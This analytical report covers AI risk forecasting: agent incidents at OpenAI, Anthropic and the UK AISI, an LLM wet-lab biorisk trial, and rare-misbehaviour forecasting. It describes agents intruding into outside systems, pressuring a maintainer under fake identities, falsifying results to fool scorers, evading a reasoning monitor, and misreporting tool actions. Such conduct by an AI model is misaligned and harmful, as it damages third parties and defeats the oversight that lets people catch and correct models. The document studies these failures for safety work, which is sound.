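Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, on 28 July, and knows of no resulting harm.

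| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts beyond what operators intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enters systems without permission | Yes | Yes | Most serious attempt failed |
| Goes unnoticed long enough to extend access | Yes | Yes, until a later review | In part, for up to three days |
| Keeps running after people try to stop it | None reported, though agents regained access after a repair | None reported | No |
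| Causes catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| What stopped it | Hugging Face's team, runs ending, OpenAI's alarm | Package registry's automatic checks in one case, the model itself in another | A human reviewer, the institute's alarm |

### The probability that an incident escalates

A risk model would turn such incidents into an annual figure like this:

catastrophes per year = agent runs per year × incidents per run × probability that an incident escalates

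Suppose, for illustration, that developers make 10 million loosely guarded runs a year and one in a million produces an incident. That gives ten incidents a year. If one incident in 10,000 escalates to a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.1%. If one in 100 does, it is about 10%. Doubling the number of incidents would only double the risk, but moving from one of these guesses about escalation to the other changes it by a factor of about a hundred.

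There are too few incidents to tell which guess is better. The disclosures can be counted as six incidents (one at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and one at the institute). None escalated, so the 95% upper bound on the escalation probability is about 39%. At ten incidents a year, that bound would allow almost four catastrophes annually. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe.

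Nuclear analysts handle this problem by using known failure rates for the safety systems that remained between the fault and a meltdown. The AI incidents provide a little data on one such barrier, detection, and it isn't encouraging. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. OpenAI's alarm came nine days after its agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials, and Anthropic learned of its incidents only by going through old transcripts.

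The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last two steps. The agents were trying to pass an exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Anyone scoring the incidents therefore has to use judgment to estimate the probability that agents with a more ambitious aim could have kept running after a shutdown or done a billion dollars of damage.

Unlike reactor engineers, AI researchers can replay part of an incident. When Anthropic restarted its research model from points partway through its attack, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns, so the model's stopping in the original incident may have been luck rather than a working safeguard. In precursor terms, this is a barrier that held during the incident but has a measured failure rate above one half. Reruns can't show how often a security team would notice an attack, and a model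 may behave differently in a rerun because it treats the situation as a simulation.

### Why the counts are hard to use

The disclosed rates differ by a factor of more than five million. At the institute, one run in 12 went wrong. Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006 (one in 23,500), and its wider search found seven in 481 million (one in 69 million). Most of the gap comes from what each organisation counted as a run. The institute set a hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. A rate is only useful alongside a figure for total use under the same conditions, which developers haven't published.

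It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Anthropic treats four runs against the same company as a single incident. OpenAI's 700 attackers would be 700 pieces of evidence if they had acted independently, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel around the time of the attack quickly joined in, which makes the attackers' actions closer to one event.

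Rates also differ between models. In the institute's tests, nine of 43 runs went wrong with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of 44 with the other five models. When Anthropic rebuilt the malicious-package scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A model may also be out of use before anyone has finished investigating what it did. OpenAI has deactivated the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

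Whether an incident is disclosed depends on who looks for it and how hard they look. In March 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. METR's statement still stands because it referred to public use, but the lack of major incidents there was little evidence of what had happened inside the company.

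Even a thorough search may miss evidence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that the outside investigators saw a small part of the episode and relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small-scale falsifications that agents had made while trying to fool the automated scorer.

### What databases and laws record

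The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if it caused actual harm and an "AI hazard" if it could plausibly have done so, which includes near misses. Using these definitions, Globaia classes the Hugging Face attack as an incident because the agents compromised real systems. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) likewise stresses the resulting unauthorized access. The scheme sorts events by the harm they did, but a precursor analyst needs to know how close they came to something much worse.

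Most databases depend on news coverage. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built the database in *RiskNet* by filtering hundreds of millions of news records, and they list uneven coverage and unclear boundaries between incidents as persistent problems in the field. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, logged fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Globaia attributes the rise to both wider use of AI and better reporting. News-based counts can't separate these two causes, and they omit incidents that laboratories don't disclose.

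Legal duties could fill that gap, but the American ones apply only to events that are already close to a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers four kinds of event, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki: access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that undermines the developer's controls outside an evaluation and raises catastrophic risk. Legislators amended the act to bring it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face has no reported injuries and took place during an evaluation, so a developer could argue that it falls outside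 all four.

The EU code of practice goes further, because its signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. It is less clear whether this covers a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but both states require a report within 24 hours when the danger is imminent. Under the California statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Neither state's list includes total use, so regulators will be able to count incidents but not calculate a rate. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records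 requests, though the state will produce a report on them from 2027. US nuclear plants, by contrast, have to report faults far short of an accident.

### Two readings of a contained incident

On a reassuring reading, the defences held even with important safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the incident is not an independent test. At Anthropic, filters already in use on one released model would have blocked the three main incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the malicious package, because that reasoning led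 it to classify the situation as not real. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the package incident and agreed to give METR wide access to the rest.

The alarming interpretation is that agents have now done what was recently a theoretical worry, and that chance helped limit the damage. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot". AISI says that human vigilance narrowly prevented worse outcomes in several of its cases, and that no technical barrier in those cases would reliably stop a more capable agent.

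These readings are compatible because they concern different factors in the multiplication. The incidents are evidence about how often agents go wrong. Their containment is also evidence about how well defences prevent escalation, but it is much weaker. If the probability of escalation were one in 1,000, there would be a 99% chance of containing six incidents in a row, and if it were one in ten, the chance would still be 53%. Six contained incidents therefore favour the lower probability by less than two to one.

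Incident data would be more useful if every record stated how far the agent got and whether a defence stopped it or the run simply ended. If defences work, the share of incidents that reach the later steps should stay small as models improve. Developers could also rerun incidents with one safeguard restored at a time, or stage harmless break-ins without warning their security staff. A company that staged 300 break-ins and caught every one could be 95% confident that its chance of missing a real one was below 1%, as long as real break-ins resembled the staged ones.

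## The wet-lab trial that tested forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Researchers have tested one step towards an AI-enabled epidemic. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site put 153 beginners in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling living material, and gave them tasks like those needed to build a virus. About half could use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. The trial had a known number of attempts and a comparison group, which the incident counts for AI agents lack, and 77 forecasters recorded their predictions before they saw the result.

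### A risk estimate tied to a test score

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It first asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert said 0.3%. It then described 13 things that AI systems might be able to do by early 2026 and, for each, asked for a new estimate assuming it had come true. For some of them, the median rose to 1.5%.

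One of the AI capabilities in the survey was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected this to happen only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it.

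Taking the answers literally would have meant raising the estimate to 1.5% that spring. But when the institute surveyed a second panel later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though o3 had by then met the condition and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels were not the same, so the forecasters didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the 1.5% evidently didn't work as a rule for turning a test score into a risk.

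This may be partly because people who think a milestone is many years off would take its arrival next year as a sign that AI is moving far faster than expected, and would raise their risk estimates partly for that reason. The experts also gave similar estimates for two very different scenarios. The median was 1.25% for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and 1.5% for a good test score. With 46 respondents, the quarter-point difference is probably noise, but the first scenario is much closer to an actual attack and should have received a clearly higher estimate.

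### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

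Keen or dexterous people were equally likely to be in either group, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is a measure of uplift. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group.

Participants got goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

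| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with language models. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

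Based on pilot work, the team assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that size. But far fewer people succeeded, and at the actual rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The gain in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, whose success rates were 62.5% without language models and 79.7% with them. However, the team tested four tasks individually without adjusting for the number of tests, and four independent tests of a useless aid would give at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of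 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because the same people took each step and a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. After seeing the data, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated the uplift for a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial's results also suggest that success at one step is related to success at others, although models usually treat steps as independent. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. Part of the difference arose because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. No such rule linked cloning to virus production, yet nine people across the two groups succeeded at both, compared with about four expected if the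 two were unrelated. A modeller who measured each task on different people and multiplied the results would have underestimated the share of people who complete all three by a factor of roughly three to five.

### How the forecasts compared

The second panel had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the panel's forecasts of the main outcome with the result.

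| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups, so the superforecasters did best and the virologists, who know the most about such work, did worst.

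That ranking is uncertain. None of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested is statistically significant, and the order stayed the same in just over three quarters of their random resamples. The ranking also depends on which quantity is scored. The virologists' medians imply that the models would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' combined model gives a factor of 1.32 for the core tasks, with wide uncertainty. Dividing one median by another only roughly recovers what people believed, but the virologists may have come closest on the relative value of AI help, and their clearest mistake was overestimating beginners' ability.

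The trial was too small to measure uplift well, but it was large enough to refute most of these forecasts of how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been about 0.4%. The 12% forecast for the internet group is more consistent with the result, since a 12% success rate would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

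Whether the trial contradicts the panel's forecast of uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The panel expected the AI models to add 15 percentage points, which is well outside the trial's 95% interval for the difference, from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The same two median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. A risk model that multiplies the chance of success by an uplift factor uses the ratio. For such a model, the trial makes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 systems implausible but doesn't rule out a doubling.

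### Too slow on the test, too optimistic about the help

The first panel underestimated AI, expecting it to take at least five years longer than it did to match the best virologists on a test. The second panel overestimated how much the resulting models would help beginners. Participants in the trial could use several models, including o3, which had reached the test milestone. Although o3 performed like a leading team of virologists on questions about failed experiments, access to it did not enable noticeably more beginners to complete the trial's experiments.

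Underestimating the speed of AI progress makes the risk estimate for 2028 too low, while overestimating AI's practical help makes it too high. An estimate containing both errors could be about right by luck, and correcting only one could make it worse. Someone who raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% after learning in April 2025 that o3 had passed the milestone would have corrected the first error but not the second.

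Test results and laboratory results differ partly because the tests involve computer work and the laboratory involves work by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts the trial with another 2026 study, in which beginners using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with language models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that having the models would have helped.

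The usual explanation, tacit knowledge (know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words), doesn't fit the pattern across tasks well. When planning the trial, the team assumed that the models would help least with cell culture, raising success from 53% to 58%, and most with molecular cloning, from 58.5% to 85.5%. Instead, cell culture, which depends heavily on technique, showed the largest gain of any task, and cloning, which includes a good deal of computer analysis, showed none.

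*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the transcripts, suggests that the models helped less than they could have because they often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested cloning materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the physical lab work was the obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the later study's count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41%. The study also reports that 2026 models no longer make some of the mistakes found in the transcripts.

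The 41% is probably too high as a success rate for everyone, since people who chose the right materials may also have been better with their hands. But the reanalysis changes what we can infer from the trial about the future. Better models would help only slowly if the barrier was clumsiness, but could remove it as soon as the next release if it was wrong advice. As a rough upper limit, if all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, cloning success in that group would have doubled, from 16% to about 32%. The share completing all three core tasks still could not have exceeded 18%, because no more than that succeeded at virus production.

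*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and that inexperience is therefore a weak protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the beginners managed cell culture in eight weeks using only the internet, but fewer than one in five managed cloning or virus production.

### From a test score to an epidemic

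Several steps separate a high test score from an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models these steps for attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti later became one of the trial's senior authors. The model starts with the number of people who have a given level of training. It then estimates what share could make a virus, how many of those would try, how many the authorities would stop, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. The trial provides evidence only about the early steps.

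| Link | Did the trial test it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system does well on a virology test | No, but earlier testing of o3 had shown it |
| The system gives a beginner useful help | Yes |
| A beginner completes separate laboratory tasks | Yes, with equipment and materials supplied |
| A beginner obtains materials and completes a whole project | No |
| Someone with the ability attempts an attack | No |
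| The attacker avoids being stopped and releases the pathogen | No |
| The pathogen spreads and causes mass deaths | No |

In Righetti's model, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning attacks. The trial's upper limit for added success was 6.9 percentage points, which suggests that mid-2025 models did not meet the laboratory part of that condition. The comparison is loose because the trial used a simpler virus than influenza and did not require participants to set up a laboratory, which made success easier, but gave them only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer.

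Three months after the first round, 65 of the second panel's 77 forecasters returned and learned the trial's outcome. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Although the trial was the best evidence yet collected on one link in the chain, this change was very small compared with the forecasters' initial disagreement. The middle half of the first-round estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasters cut their estimates of beginners' ability to complete a full virus-making procedure by noticeably more.

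The institute also asked the panel to estimate outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without. The median estimate rose only to 0.7%, despite the fivefold uplift. It rose to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did.

The forecasts rise by less than beginners' success does, which would be consistent if forecasters believed that only about a third of the risk came from the people the trial studied. Suppose that this part of the risk grows in proportion to beginners' success and the rest stays fixed. A fivefold rise in success then raises the total from 0.3% to 0.7% if the beginners' part starts as a third of it, and a tenfold rise raises the total from 0.3% to 1.3% if that part starts as 37%. The remaining risk would include trained biologists, states and laboratory accidents, which the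 question also counted. On that view, even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps beginners would leave most of the estimate untested. However, few forecasters are likely to have done this calculation, and medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's beliefs.

A small revision was also reasonable because the trial tested 2025 models and the forecast was for 2028. The panel's estimates were much closer together in the second round, but this is harder to interpret. The forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some may have moved towards the group.

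The trial also did not test safeguards, since it used models with their filters switched off and supplied the materials. In the first panel's scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the median expert's risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. That is a larger change than the trial result produced, and it rests entirely on the experts' judgment.

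### Whether the better predictors deserve more weight

Parry and colleagues scored each forecaster on 12 questions about the trial. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Before the results came out, these 15 people's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Afterwards, their median fell to 0.10%, compared with 0.2% for all returning forecasters.

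One argument for preferring the lower figure is that the 15 showed a better understanding than their colleagues of what beginners can do, which is one step on the way to an epidemic. Someone who is badly wrong about that step has probably let the mistake affect their final estimate. The panel can't be scored on epidemics, so this may be the most relevant record of its accuracy available.

All 12 questions concerned a single trial, in which success rates were lower than most people expected. Anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well, and would also have given a low number for the epidemic, without knowing more than anyone else about either. The virology test would help to separate insight from general scepticism, because people who thought AI was far from matching experts were wrong. A forecaster who expected both AI's early success on that test and the low success rates in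 the trial would have a much stronger claim to extra weight than one who expected only the low success rates.

The difference between the figures is also small for a group of 15. The middle half of the accurate group's estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range nearly as wide as the whole panel's, and Parry and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the top fifth was arbitrary. Using only the better predictors' estimates would lower the panel's figure by 40%, to 0.18%. Because their record covers so little, a modest adjustment towards 0.18% is easier to defend than adopting it outright.

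### Repeating the trial with newer models

The trial tested models that developers have since replaced several times. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, and the panel's median forecast for a repeat is 7% success with language models in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

METR (2026), written by one of the people who ran the trial, proposes running a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR suggests using the trials to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model. METR also warns that the first trial covered one kind of threat,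 and that studying whether AI helps teams of experts will be considerably harder.

Tests that cost less than wet-lab trials need checking. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about new models, although some of the hardest still do. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a small study of whether the company's new model helped beginners plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model did. The participants never entered a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says its own wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

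A repeat of the same size probably could not show whether the panel's new forecasts were right. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would need about 700 per group, nine times as many as Active Site had, to have the same chance of detecting a rise to the 11% forecast for 2030. A smaller trial could still detect the fivefold uplift that would have worried the forecasters most. Researchers could also learn more from tasks that about half of beginners complete, such as cell culture, than from a combined measure that only nine of 153 people achieved.

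## Forecasts of rare AI misbehaviour compared with what was later observed

The wet-lab trial took eight weeks to produce nine successes. Language models answer billions of queries a day, so a developer who predicts that a new model will misbehave in 20 of every 100,000 replies can check the prediction soon after release by counting the cases. Researchers have made such predictions either by extrapolating from a few hundred test queries to many thousands or by having an unreleased model continue conversations that people had with its predecessor.

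### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests. By the rule of three, it could still comply with as many as 3,000 of the next million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study done mostly at Anthropic. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may be refused a thousand times and then get a harmful answer. The chance that a given request produces a harmful answer is its elicitation probability. Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest.

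The researchers first estimate this probability for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Then they turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods. The theory allows three shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the share of queries above a high score shrinks by a constant factor with each further step up the scale. If that is right, the top scores lie on a straight line:

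score of the worst query in n = a + b × log n

The researchers fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend it to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

The straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the probability p by the same number. In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the tenth-worst query has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the bad output and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase in queries.

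| Number of queries | Worst query's chance of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

Drawing one answer from each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no bad outputs. But if people sent each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one bad output would be about a third, because the other queries add to the risk from the worst one. The forecast also depends heavily on a few queries. If the worst test query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad output, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90.

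### How close the extrapolations came

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. For four versions of Claude, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made each forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. The line-fitting method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A low forecast matters because it can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is.

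The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In many of these cases, the forecast and true probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the probability of such an answer would exceed one half for the worst query.

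Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to write it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original repeatedly. Their brute-force runs also show how much testing each request once can miss. Of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when asked once, but with 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times.

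Neither team compared its forecasts with what real users did. Jones and colleagues used the same generator for their "deployment" queries and their test queries. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, measured 30% of them and accurately predicted the worst cases in the rest. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the result provides little evidence about requests on new subjects. Both studies are good evidence that risk grows predictably with the number of queries as long as nothing else changes.

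### Forecasts checked against real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts of misbehaviour against actual traffic for three releases in the GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method takes anonymized ChatGPT conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counts them in real replies. The categories are refined versions of ones that some of the researchers had developed for tests built from production traffic, published in December 2025.

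The GPT-5.4 forecasts came closest to a proper prediction. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The team did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
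|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of what was later observed, and the other five were all too low. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

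Across the releases, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew the old rates would get most of the ordering right. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. In the team's preregistered test, the forecasts were no better overall than this naive method.

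The simulation's forecasts did better where a behaviour's rate changed a lot. They were more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. They also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in prohibited content across the three releases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, got seven right. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse, which the old rate can't show.

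Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation ran the new model in a slightly different software environment from the live one. When the team removed that difference, the largest remaining error was about a factor of 2.5. If better engineering can make the two environments match, later forecasts should be noticeably more accurate.

### Why anyone could tell that a forecast was wrong

The calculator-hacking forecast implied about 12 cases in the 700,000 conversations that OpenAI sampled over two weeks, while the observed rate implies about 246. About 4,000 conversations would typically be enough to favour the observed rate over the forecast by 20 to 1. For the epidemic estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year, it would take 247 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate as strongly.

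These forecasts can be tested quickly because there are many trials and the outcomes arrive soon, but the test also needs a defined event. Williams and colleagues fixed the grader's instructions in advance so that nobody could reinterpret a failure later. If the grader misses some kind of deception, it misses it both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate. Rarer events are also harder to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts and confirmed four incidents.

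### Changed users, adaptive attackers and new failures

Every extrapolation assumes that future queries will resemble current ones. But people find new uses for more capable models, and misbehaviour rates change even while the model stays the same. For the typical category, OpenAI found that rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. To test how much the choice of conversations matters, OpenAI repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. It is encouraging that such old chats are still useful, but the comparison covers only ordinary chat. The forecasts also left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files.

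Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption more badly, because attackers don't send random queries but reuse whatever works. In Angell and colleagues' data, one request about spreading xenophobia had roughly a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, but an ordinary rewording had a 19% chance. Someone who found the 1 in 10 query in the invented example above and sent it ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who adapts can therefore make a bad output likely in far fewer queries than forecast.

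New kinds of failure are hard to forecast because a forecast needs a defined category of events to count. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures emerge only when a model meets the full range of real use. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release, but this is only one case and the behaviour was fairly common. Their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic could reliably detect only behaviours that occur at least three times in 100,000 replies. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

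Agents are harder still to simulate, because their next step depends on files, networks and other people's computers. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI has tried having a second model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, an AI judge picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

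### Models that suspect a test

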